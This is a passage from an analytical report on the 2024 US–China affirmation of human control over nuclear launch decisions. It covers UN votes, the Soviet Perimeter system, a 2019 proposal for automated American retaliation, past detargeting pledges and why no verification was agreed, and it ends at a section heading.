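The complaint about benefits accurately describes the text. The preamble lists malfunctions, hallucinations, bias and shorter response times, and it mentions opportunities only for verifying and carrying out disarmament. A government that thinks a trained system could filter out false alarms might fear that such a text would count against a safer design. However, paragraph 1 would still allow that system if people controlled and oversaw it, so the complaint applies more to the preamble's balance than to the duty.

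Russia's complaint was about the order of discussions. The states that run nuclear command systems know most about them, so there is some sense in having those states talk first. But in July 2026 the Arms Control Association could find no active talks among them on putting the principle into practice.

China's reason is the least clear. RSIS calls its reasoning similar to that of the other recognised nuclear states, but those states gave two different reasons, and Beijing could have shared either. China still supported the principle. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman later said that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control" and warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. His warning about influence on decisions is closer to the critics' worry than anything in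 the Lima sentence.

Only outside interpretation is available for India. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, finds little sign that New Delhi will automate its nuclear command soon, because political leaders tightly control the weapons. But it argues that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" while other nuclear states change their positions.

The best-known American objection was to a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly's First Committee, responsible for disarmament, voted on the same day as 80/23, 6 November 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said the broader text risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. The 2025 text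 mainly urged states to study the subject and arranged three days of discussion in 2026, so the objection is to where such discussions might lead. It deserves some weight, because UN agenda items come back and a later text can ask for more. The administration also thinks it is in a race with China, and Trump has warned that broad restraints could hand China an advantage.

Neither France nor Britain opposed the broader text or abstained on it. Their quarrel was with the nuclear resolution in particular.

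The Assembly also set up a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, which is to meet from January 2027 to September 2029. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists eight suggested areas for the group's work, which include warheads, missiles and nuclear material but not command systems.

### Why a state can affirm the principle and reject the demand

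A state that already keeps humans in control of nuclear-use decisions may still refuse an agreement that requires it to do so and to explain how. It would lose nothing by keeping humans in control, but it would object to other states having the right to demand this, and perhaps to describing its controls.

France and Britain are close to his position. Their joint promise of 2022 with the United States already covers much of paragraph 1, but they voted no. In the spring of 2026 the United States, Russia and France did part of what paragraph 2 calls for by stating their positions in reports to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. A government can reword or drop its own statement, but if it votes for a demand, it accepts that other states may set the terms and later ask how it has met them. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear states wanted to guard against such expectations, though the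 governments did not give this as a reason for this vote.

The two texts also differ in scope, which matters especially for China and the United States. The Lima sentence covers a leader's choice, whereas Paragraph 1 could cover every sensor and relay in a command system, which in the American case means about 250 separate systems. Xi could therefore affirm the Lima sentence and abstain on Paragraph 1 without contradicting himself.

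A government may also hold back a promise it doesn't mind making because it wants something in return. In 2024 an analyst suggested in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* that Moscow might prefer to add the human-control pledge to the wider security issues it wants to negotiate with Washington. In the same article, Jeremy Chan of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought that Beijing agreed with the norm but might not say so while other disputes were unresolved. Beijing stated its agreement a few months later in a meeting with the American president.

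For these reasons the votes are weak evidence that anyone plans to automate a launch. They are better evidence that nuclear-armed states don't want other UN members asking about their command systems. That reluctance is a serious problem for advocates of a checkable agreement. Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, conceded to the South China Morning Post that a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. He also said countries broadly agree that nuclear command should stay strictly outside the reach of AI. But the three governments that voted no because the text left out AI's benefits in nuclear command can't hold that view.

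Jiang still wants the red lines on military AI agreed within the UN as soon as possible, according to Fudan University. The votes make a bilateral route look more promising. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, urged him to reaffirm human control with Xi and hand the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. Those experts could start with a hotline or an exchange of written policies, because each side would know without inspections whether the other had answered the phone or sent the document.

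## Whether either government has a reason to hand a launch to a machine

A government can share its written policy on nuclear launches without revealing whether it has a machine that could carry one out. This matters more if the government would want such a machine. The earlier argument that the Lima promise is self-enforcing assumed that neither the United States nor China would want one, because a false launch could lead to the destruction of a country's own cities. The Soviet Union faced the same choice during the Cold War and built at least part of an automatic system.

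### When an automatic reply looks attractive

An automatic launcher is useful only when an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut their communications, and nobody left alive has both the authority and the means to fire its surviving weapons. An enemy who thought this outcome likely might be tempted to strike first. A machine that would retaliate anyway removes that temptation, provided the enemy knows about it.

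A government has less reason to hand a launch to a machine if people would probably still be able to order a reply after an attack. In a hypothetical example, a government puts the chance of a surprise attack on its leaders at one in 1,000 a year and expects half of such attacks to leave nobody able to order a reply. The machine would matter in one year out of 2,000. If the government trained deputies and protected its communications until only one such attack in twenty had that effect, the machine would matter in one year out of 20,000, but its risk of launching by mistake would be the same.

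The governments most open to the idea are therefore likely to be those that doubt their second strike, meaning their ability to retaliate after an attack. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a related argument in SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019). A weaker nuclear state that expects to lose a conventional war "at machine speed" may authorise early nuclear use in advance, adopt launch on warning or, in the worst case, strike first. He adds that this pressure comes from the speed of war, so hypersonic missiles could create it without any AI.

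### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s took the possibility of a surprise attack seriously. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said that the agency's main objective from 1981 was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Other documents in the collection show that senior figures in the military, the intelligence services and the Politburo feared a Western first strike in 1983, to varying degrees.

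The most direct testimony about the Soviet response comes from Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had been responsible for their control systems. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes a summary of an interview he gave in Moscow in December 1992. He said the main aim was to be able to launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected an attack. Satellites would give about thirty minutes' notice, and radar would confirm the attack about fourteen minutes before the first impact. An order took thirteen seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, so a leader could deliberate for more than ten minutes and still fire in time.

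A second system, which Russians call Perimeter or the Dead Hand, covered the case in which no leader was left. As Korobushin described it, a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger several command rockets in heavily protected silos. The rockets would then transmit launch codes to all the remaining missiles, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was off and was meant to be activated only in a crisis.

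Other witnesses disagree about how automatic the system was. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report General Andrian Danilevich's testimony that the Soviets explored automatic triggers but judged them too dangerous and unreliable and stopped developing them. Several other interviewees said the automatic trigger did enter service, for use in crises. The command rockets could also be launched manually. According to Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, the system had to detect signs of a nuclear explosion and the loss of the military leadership before three officers deep in a bunker would launch the rockets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, retelling an article in *Wired*, describes one man with a launch button.

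Korobushin was in a good position to know, but the record of what he said is an English summary written from notes. His point that people would switch the system on only in a crisis has some support from Bruce Blair, whose American timetable was used earlier. The Independent reported Blair's claim that a coded instruction from the Kremlin would activate the system. Other specialists thought his account of the system unlikely but not impossible. It remains unsettled whether anyone had to act after activation.

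The answer affects how the Lima wording would apply to a system like Perimeter. If very junior officers in a bunker made the final choice, humans controlled the decision. If Korobushin was right, the last human act was to switch the system on, and a government could claim that this was the decision.

Perimeter had one safety advantage over launch on warning. It waited for explosions, so the false satellite alarm of 1983 could not have triggered it. But an accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might have produced the light, radiation and blast that its sensors detected, while also silencing the leadership. An officer in the bunker might then have been the only safeguard, and Field gives a reason to doubt how well that would have worked. In a study he describes, pilots said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they believed it anyway,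 and afterwards they told the researchers that there had been other evidence.

Defenders of Perimeter could also argue that it made a hasty launch by the leaders less likely. Thompson's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* quotes Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who worked on it, as saying that it removes "unique responsibility from high politicians and the military". A general secretary who trusted Perimeter could wait through a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. This is the best argument for an automatic reply, but it depends on the leader waiting, and Korobushin's account suggests that the Soviet Union also prepared to launch on warning.

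Russia may still have the system. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a translation of a Russian news report, cites Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the rocket forces' main staff, on its modernisation. Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was in place but on lower alert. Frank Sauer, in the 2019 SIPRI volume, considers its status and full scope unknown.

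A rival's automatic launcher may stay secret, even though a secret machine can't deter anyone and a state that built one would seem to have a reason to announce it. Moscow evidently saw no such reason with Perimeter, because specialists were still arguing about whether the system existed after the Soviet Union had collapsed. According to ABC News, when Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said he hoped "the Soviets were more sensible than that", though he may have been guarding a secret.

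### The American proposal of 2019

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States consider an automatic system of its own. They start from what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but missiles take half an hour or less. They quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who says a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. In Blair's timetable, the president has not yet heard the response options by then.

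Their system would have the president decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They stress that it would be much more than a dead man's switch, because it would make "its own assessment of the inbound threat". It would therefore not have to wait for an explosion. That wait was Perimeter's main protection against false alarms, and without it a run of bad sensor data could be enough to trigger a launch.

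The article is more tentative than its title. It lists three alternatives to its proposal: a force better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when an attack looks imminent, and missiles placed close enough to rivals to push them into negotiations. It does not focus on choosing among the four options. It acknowledges that nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars, and suggests that AI is perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack and pick a planned response. Few of the proposal's critics would reject such decision support entirely.

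One of them, O'Brien (2019), disputes in *Whither Skynet?* that warning time has shrunk much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long flight, so a president would have more time. The Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports, but it can't reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where Strategic Command has its headquarters. He concedes that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but says the danger has existed for decades. That doesn't show that a president could respond to it in time.

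His second objection is stronger. Lowther and McGiffin mention a computer that has mastered the board game Go, and O'Brien points out that a Go player always knows where the pieces are. But in a crisis an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and then destroy them. An automatic system would have to determine whether a lost satellite link meant a nuclear attack, a fault or a conventional strike on a communications company. If it were designed to ignore such losses, it might also ignore a nuclear attack.

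He does favour AI for sorting intelligence. In 1962 the United States photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts linked the photographs only in January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software might have linked them while American leaders were still planning an invasion.

### Ways to retaliate without a machine

Horowitz told Field that the United States would probably not build an automatic launch system because it is confident in its ability to launch a second strike. A country that can always retaliate can tolerate some loss of warning time. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. But an automatic launch would save those people only if fear of it prevented the attack or if it destroyed missiles the enemy had not yet fired.

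Submarines protect the weapons, but somebody still has to order their use. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, restored mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and a "Letter of Last Resort". Britain's letters are handwritten instructions from the prime minister that a submarine captain opens if the government no longer exists. A letter serves the same purpose as Perimeter did, but the captain can listen to the radio, wait a week or conclude that the evidence is too weak.

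The letter is a form of predelegation, in which a leader gives a subordinate launch authority in advance. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave senior American commanders limited advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Predelegation lets more people start a nuclear war, and a frightened commander can misread a situation as badly as a machine can. Horowitz counts early predelegation among the unstable postures in the 2019 SIPRI volume. It is nonetheless an easy substitute for automation for a government afraid of losing its leaders, and the Lima affirmation permits it. A state could therefore respond to the fear behind Perimeter in a dangerous way while keeping to the affirmation.

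Leaders usually dislike giving up control to anyone. Burr and Savranskaya recount that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to push a button during a 1972 exercise, and asked his defence minister whether it was "definitely an exercise". His prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, forbade even discussion of launch on warning. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Russians automated because "they don't trust their people to use the weapon". He offers no evidence for this, and Korobushin's testimony suggests the reason was fear of an American strike. Distrust also fits poorly with the accounts in which a few officers still had to take the last step.

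Leaders' wishes may not determine what their governments build. After a stroke in 1976, Brezhnev was largely inactive, and decisions about strategic forces passed to the missile industry, which produced systems the armed forces had not asked for. Burr and Savranskaya do not link this to Perimeter. Still, the argument that no leader would hand a launch to a machine assumes that the leader is attentive.

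### China's reasons and China's habits

In theory, China has more reason than the United States to worry about losing its leaders. Since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its force has to survive an attack and then retaliate. RSIS cites estimates of about 600 warheads in China's stockpile and roughly 3,700 in the American one. Power is also so concentrated in Xi that outsiders can't tell who, if anyone, could order retaliation after his death.

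China traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. This worked against an automatic launch, because people would have had to join warheads and missiles before firing. The practice fits Cunningham's finding that Chinese leaders chose control over the survival of the missiles when the two conflicted.

This physical obstacle is shrinking. In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos in three fields in northern and western China. In its annual report on China's armed forces, published in December 2025, the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into them. It also described progress towards an "early-warning counterstrike", in which satellites and radars would detect an attack and China would launch before the enemy's warheads landed. The Pentagon has an interest in describing its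 main rival as dangerous, and satellite photographs can't show whether a closed silo contains a warhead. But Chinese officers have discussed the same posture. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese military's own academy, argued that China could launch after confirming that enemy missiles were in flight, and that this would be consistent with no first use.

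An early-warning counterstrike might reduce the appeal of an automatic reply, because China would launch its missiles before the enemy could hit them. It would also leave Xi with minutes to decide, where earlier Chinese leaders expected to have hours or days, and that pressure is behind the American proposal. The Soviet Union wanted both launch on warning and a dead hand, so adopting launch on warning doesn't guarantee that China would reject an automatic system. But if China fired on a false alarm, it would break its oldest nuclear promise, not to use nuclear weapons first, so leaders who take that promise seriously should want a person to check the alarm.

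Chinese writing on AI mostly concerns uses other than launch decisions. RSIS reports a debate among Chinese experts about situational awareness, precision guidance and missile targeting, and the scholars whom Saalman surveyed for SIPRI hoped for more reliable warning. In these accounts, none of them argues for letting a machine launch, but their silence is weak evidence because Chinese authors can't write freely about the command system. The official white paper of 2025 is slightly better evidence. In it, Beijing said that human control should "prevent unauthorized actions", which reflects a worry about weapons that act without its permission. Some Chinese nuclear scientists have also argued for restraint in the past, though RSIS doubts how much influence they have now that power is so centralised.

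On this evidence, China seems unlikely to automate a launch. It looks much more likely to expand the use of AI in its warning system, and it might also give some officers advance authority to fire. The Lima affirmation restricts neither step.

### What American law and policy rule out

The United States has less reason to hand a launch to a machine because it has submarines at sea, a line of presidential succession and long practice in planning for the loss of Washington. McGuire told ChinaTalk that removing the human decision "adds substantial risk for minimal benefit". Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official, added that the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without AI, but chose not to.

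Congress addressed part of this choice in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which states that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Vaddi reads it as going further than the Pentagon's 2022 promise or the Lima sentence. He thinks that if a president delegated a nuclear decision to a regional commander, that commander would also have to act personally. He says that in the same law Congress supported using AI to combine sensor data and intelligence, and told the Pentagon not to let AI add risk to strategic forces.

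The 2019 proposal exposes a gap in the provision. Lowther and McGiffin want AI to detect the attack, choose the response and direct the forces, but they do not say whether crews would still turn the keys. If crews did, a lawyer could argue that the system complied, because people would be taking positive action to execute a decision the president made months earlier. "Should not" is also mild language for a prohibition.

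The Trump administration's promise of May 2026 is harder to evade, because it requires a human in the loop for informing the president's decisions as well as executing them. An AI that assessed the attack by itself would break that promise on any natural reading. But the administration made the promise in a report to a treaty conference, and a later report could drop it. Trump also skipped the Nuclear Posture Review, in which each administration since 1994 had set out its nuclear policy, so RSIS is unsure how much of the earlier policy still applies.

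Strategic Command's statements to Congress in 2025 and 2026 were about AI that supports human decisions, and neither commander suggested automatic launch. According to Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesperson also said in 2026 that there was no policy discussion under way about letting AI make the launch decision.

The American position would be less secure if AI made submarines easier to find. McGuire calls himself "profoundly worried" and thinks the United States can't count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, but says even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how Washington deploys its forces. SIPRI warned in 2025 that autonomous systems able to hunt nuclear forces could undermine second strikes generally. McGuire would still build the new Columbia-class submarines, though he notes that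 such purchases commit the country for 30 to 50 years. If the oceans became transparent in that time, the United States would have the doubts about its second strike that China may have now, and a future administration might take more interest in the 2019 proposal. Shanahan expects that, without agreements or established norms, states will become more likely to put AI directly into their command systems. He adds that even a mistaken belief that a rival was reducing human oversight could be destabilising.

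## Why no verification was agreed

Neither government is known to have explained why the Lima affirmation had no verification measures. Sullivan explained the affirmation's purpose to reporters but didn't discuss verification, and neither readout mentions it. Any account of the reasons is therefore partly inference. A reason can explain the outcome only if it already applied in November 2024.

### The form and the calendar

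Inspectors need written terms, such as which sites they may visit, how much notice they must give and what they may record. The US–Russian New START treaty let each side make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). That treaty drew on agreements going back to 1991, whereas Washington and Beijing had no such agreements to build on.

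Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* describes an earlier speech in which Sullivan said the White House would try to draw China towards arms control talks. It would also seek a global accord that AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human in the decision loop. His plan in Lima was more modest, to begin with "basic principles, and build from there", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), and he said that whether China took further steps "will be up to them". When a reporter suggested that officials had negotiated the sentence on human control in advance, Sullivan didn't dispute it, but nothing public suggests that they discussed more than its wording.

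The affirmation came nine weeks before Trump's inauguration. Biden's officials could not have promised that the next administration would admit Chinese inspectors to American command posts, and without that promise, China had little reason to open its own.

The coming change of president explains the lack of verification in 2024 much better than in the two years since. No such change was due when Trump and Xi set up their AI dialogue in 2026, and, as War on the Rocks points out, it has no verification either. Governments also choose the form of their agreements. Biden and Xi could have announced talks about inspection without settling any terms, so the form of the affirmation is probably more a result of the lack of agreement on verification than a cause of it.

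### China's refusal to hold nuclear talks

American and Chinese officials met for nuclear arms control talks on 6 November 2023. The Americans pressed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for steps to reduce risk, but the meeting reportedly achieved little, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). Washington then suggested better crisis communications, measures to lower tensions in space and advance notice of strategic missile tests. By May 2024 China had "declined a follow-on meeting" and given no substantive response, according to a State Department spokesperson quoted by Asia Financial. None of the reported suggestions involved inspectors, and since Beijing would not discuss even advance notice of missile tests, it was not going to discuss visits to its command posts.

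On 17 July 2024, Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said China would "hold off" on a new round of consultations because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. The ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The State Department replied that linking the talks to the arms sales "undermines strategic stability".

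Arms sales to Taiwan may have been a real grievance for Beijing, but they can't be the whole explanation for its reluctance. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages, worth a little over $1 billion, that Washington approved between the November meeting and July. Nearly two-thirds of that amount was approved in June, after China had already turned down the follow-on meeting.

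China's older objection is that its arsenal is much smaller. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Chinese officials say the two larger powers have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. This is a reasonable objection to warhead limits, since a freeze would lock in China's inferiority, but a poor one to checks on human control. A rule about who decides to launch applies equally to large and small arsenals and would not require any state to give up a weapon. The size of China's arsenal still matters indirectly, because a small force is easier to disable and so has more to lose from openness.

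China does cooperate on some nuclear matters. It and Russia have agreed to notify each other of missile launches, and it voluntarily warned the United States and others before test-firing missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi's published remarks at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. But that morning Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had responded to his proposals by asking whether he would cut 2,000 weapons. If he was describing recent conversations accurately, Beijing had dropped the demand only in public.

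Officials of the two countries met quietly in 2026, on the sidelines of larger gatherings, to discuss American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing, but they had not met on arms control itself since November 2023. The lack of arms control talks was a real obstacle when Biden and Xi met in Lima, but it depends on decisions in Beijing that can change quickly. China was still refusing to endorse human control of nuclear use a few weeks before it did so.

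### The end of New START

New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down Putin's offer to keep to the central limits while the two sides worked on one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China, but in December 2026 there were still no negotiations with Russia or China. Trump told Reuters after Shenzhen that he loved the concept of limits but that agreeing to them was "a very hard thing for me as a president to do", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia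 will be very hard* (2026).

The New START inspection system was already failing when the affirmation was made in Lima in November 2024. The pandemic halted on-site inspections in 2020, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further, and Washington and Moscow fell back largely on their own intelligence. Anyone proposing inspections to China in 2024 would have had to point to a model that had already stopped working. The treaty never applied to China or covered command systems, and it lapsed fifteen months after the Lima meeting, so its end can't explain why the affirmation lacked verification.

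New START's expiry matters more for future arms control. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China, Russia and the United States could all voluntarily observe the treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach anyway. It warns that even this arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. If that is true of missiles, which countries can count by satellite, reassuring anyone about software will be harder.

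### What satellites can't count

A missile silo takes months to dig, stays in place and is visible in photographs, which is how outsiders learned of China's 300 new silos. New START inspectors could visit a declared base and compare what they found with what Russia had reported.

Whether a missile needs a human order to launch may depend on a few lines of code. A government could show an inspector one version and run another elsewhere, or change the code after the inspector left. Procedures are just as hard to verify. A written order requiring two officers to approve a launch is evidence of peacetime practice, but a commander could replace it in a crisis.

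Vaddi comes closest to giving an official account of this problem. He told ChinaTalk that people outside government often ask how to make the human-control statements "into something real", and that this leads to the hard question of how each country is integrating AI into its armed forces, which is "obviously a well-kept secret". He was speaking in a personal capacity and did not say that the problem came up in the talks before Lima.

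### The detargeting pledges

The United States had made unverified promises about the settings of nuclear systems before. In the 1990s it exchanged pledges with Russia, and then with China, not to aim missiles at each other.

Clinton and Boris Yeltsin made the first pledge on 14 January 1994. In the *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994), they promised to order the strategic missiles under their command detargeted by 30 May. They added that their countries would no longer operate nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". The pledge grew out of talks between the two defence ministries. It was more precise than the Lima sentence because it specified the weapons, the action and the deadline. Britain made a similar promise that year.

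After the pledge took effect, three of the four American strategic missile types carried no target data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so the Americans set it to areas of open ocean. Felgenhauer, a Russian defence editor, thought that Russian missiles received their targets together with the launch signal, as he wrote in a 1994 column, *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort*. If so, Russia had "very little to detarget".

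Detargeting could be reversed quickly, in "seconds to minutes" according to the Federation of American Scientists. In January 1995 General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's land-based missiles, told an American television programme that he could retarget and launch them from his war room, "most in a matter of minutes". His remark appears in *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (1997), congressional testimony by a critic of the pledge, but Sergeyev had no obvious reason to belittle an agreement his own president had signed. A delay of seconds would hardly matter in a half-hour flight. A report reproduced by the Federation (1998) found that both governments admitted detargeting would barely slow a nuclear exchange.

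The Chinese pledge followed on 27 June 1998, when President Jiang Zemin, meeting Clinton in Beijing, announced that the two countries "will not target the strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other". Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports that China had earlier resisted, insisting that Washington also promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia had made both promises in a 1994 statement with China, but Clinton made only the detargeting pledge. When a reporter asked what he had conceded, he replied that American policy on first use had not changed, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (1998). Jiang then restated the detargeting pledge and China's no-first-use policy as separate points, ending each with the words "full stop".

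In both 1998 and 2024, China resisted an American request for a statement about nuclear weapons, then agreed at a summit to one that nobody could check. It received no promise on first use in 1998 and is not known to have received one in Lima. The lack of inspection may have made both statements easier for China to accept, though no Chinese official is known to have said so.

Clinton was wrong to claim that detargeting would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, because the pledge affected where a missile would land, not whether it would launch. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports a more careful claim by supporters of the Russian pledge, that a missile launched by accident would not reach a strategic target. Bruce Blair disputed even this for Russian missiles, which he said would automatically revert to their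 previous targets. The pledge's main practical benefit to American cities therefore depended on a detail of Russian engineering that Americans couldn't inspect.

Most analysts concluded that the pledges were largely symbolic, though supporters valued the symbol as a sign of how far relations had improved. *Nukes Without Targets* (The Moscow Times, 1994), an early assessment, noted that some observers had called the Russian pledge "purely symbolic, totally unverifiable", but expected far-reaching effects on nuclear planning. In *China adds 6 ICBMs to Arsenal*, a *Washington Times* article that the Republican National Committee circulated, Gertz (1998) reported that the CIA had counted 13 of China's 18 long-range missiles as aimed at American cities before the summit. Nobody could verify that this had changed. The committee wanted to embarrass Clinton, but Diamond records the same criticism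 of such pledges.

Even the content of an unverified promise could be unclear. In May 1997 Yeltsin announced in Paris that Russia would remove the "warheads" from missiles aimed at NATO countries, but his aides quickly explained that he meant only the target data. Removing warheads would have been a serious step, because putting them back takes much longer than reloading targets. China's practice of keeping most warheads apart from its missiles probably did more to prevent an accidental nuclear strike on the United States than the pledge did.

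### What openness could cost

To convince a sceptical American inspector that people control its launches, China would have to show how a warning reaches Xi, which links carry his order, and what happens if he is dead or those links fail. An attacker who wanted to prevent Chinese retaliation would want the same information. Inspecting the software would create a similar problem, because a rival who studied a trained warning system might find inputs that make it miss an attack or report one that isn't happening.

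Beijing has specific grounds for this fear. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that part of American nuclear strategy is to threaten an adversary's nuclear forces, and that Washington would not want to give up its advantages in finding submarines because it would need them in a nuclear war. Destroying the command system would be another way to disable an adversary's nuclear forces. China's silence about who could order retaliation after Xi's death may protect it, since an attacker can't be sure that killing him would prevent retaliation.

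Secrecy is a weaker argument against verification than governments might like. Blair published a minute-by-minute account of an American launch decision, and the general sequence has been public for years without any obvious harm to deterrence. A state can even gain by letting its rival know that its command would survive an attack. The case for secrecy is strong for codes, communication routes and software, but fairly weak for the rule that a named official must approve a launch. Washington keeps its own codes, routes and software secret, so it could hardly ask Beijing to disclose the same details. The surviving public accounts of the Lima meeting don't mention secrecy as a reason, so its influence there is inferred from how both governments behave elsewhere.

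### No expected breach

Neither government seems to have expected the other to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, though the evidence is solid only for the United States. Sullivan denied any imminent risk, and Washington pursued the pledge although its own AI commission warned that nobody could verify it. Beijing has not said publicly whether it feared an American breach.

Nobody is known to have proposed inspections, probably because a government that expects its rival to comply gains little from them and would have to open its own command system in exchange. This is also the reason most likely to disappear without warning. A credible report that China had tested an automatic launcher would make Washington want inspectors immediately, just when Beijing would be least willing to admit them. If the report were false, Beijing would have to either tolerate the suspicion or reveal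 secrets to disprove it.

### Which obstacles better relations would remove

The 1994 pledge is a rough test of how much political relations affect verification. Washington and Moscow were on unusually good terms. They had signed START I, a treaty with monitoring measures, three years earlier, and their defence ministries were already discussing the subject. They still arranged no checks on where their missiles were pointed. Perhaps the pledge was too minor to be worth checking, or perhaps nobody could see how to check it. Either explanation could also apply to the Lima sentence, even if the United States and China became friendly.

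The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can learn almost nothing from a visit about a setting that officers can change in minutes. Under New START's schedule, inspectors would have visited about once every twenty days. An automatic launch system would probably take years to build, so an inspector would have a better chance of finding one. Once a government had built it, though, officers could keep it switched off until a crisis, as Korobushin said the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

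The 1998 summit is a second clue. On the day Clinton and Jiang exchanged their unverified pledge, their governments also agreed on inspection visits to confirm that American high-technology exports were where they were supposed to be, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998). China could accept foreign inspectors when they were looking for a particular machine at a known address and Washington could withhold the next shipment, but neither condition applies to a nuclear command system.

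Better relations could restart the consultations that stopped in 2023, and perhaps produce a launch-notification agreement or the Chinese risk-reduction centre that the European Council on Foreign Relations proposes. They would not make software visible, and it is harder to say whether they would reduce secrecy, because its value depends on how vulnerable a country's forces are. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. That growth makes limits on numbers harder to negotiate, but a China more confident of surviving a first strike might feel safer explaining how its leaders would order retaliation.

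## What inspection of command systems would have to show

An inspector can check a command system for "human control" only if the phrase is first turned into a claim that evidence could contradict. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) called for agreements that would turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A suitable claim might be that no system can produce or send a valid launch order without an action by an authorized person. A single order that got through without such an action would refute it. Compliance with the agreement that Scott Bessent described after Shenzhen, which Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) also quotes, would be much harder to disprove. If humans only have to be "involved" in military decisions, an inspector who finds one officer somewhere in the process has to report compliance.

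A "valid" order in this claim is one that the crews or machines receiving it would accept. "Authorized" leaves room for predelegation, so a commander with advance authority would satisfy the claim, as would a British submarine captain following the prime minister's letter. The claim is weak on timing, because a government with a system like Perimeter could call switching it on the required action. To exclude that, the claim has to require a person to act separately for each order, at the time it is sent.

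### Declaring where orders are made

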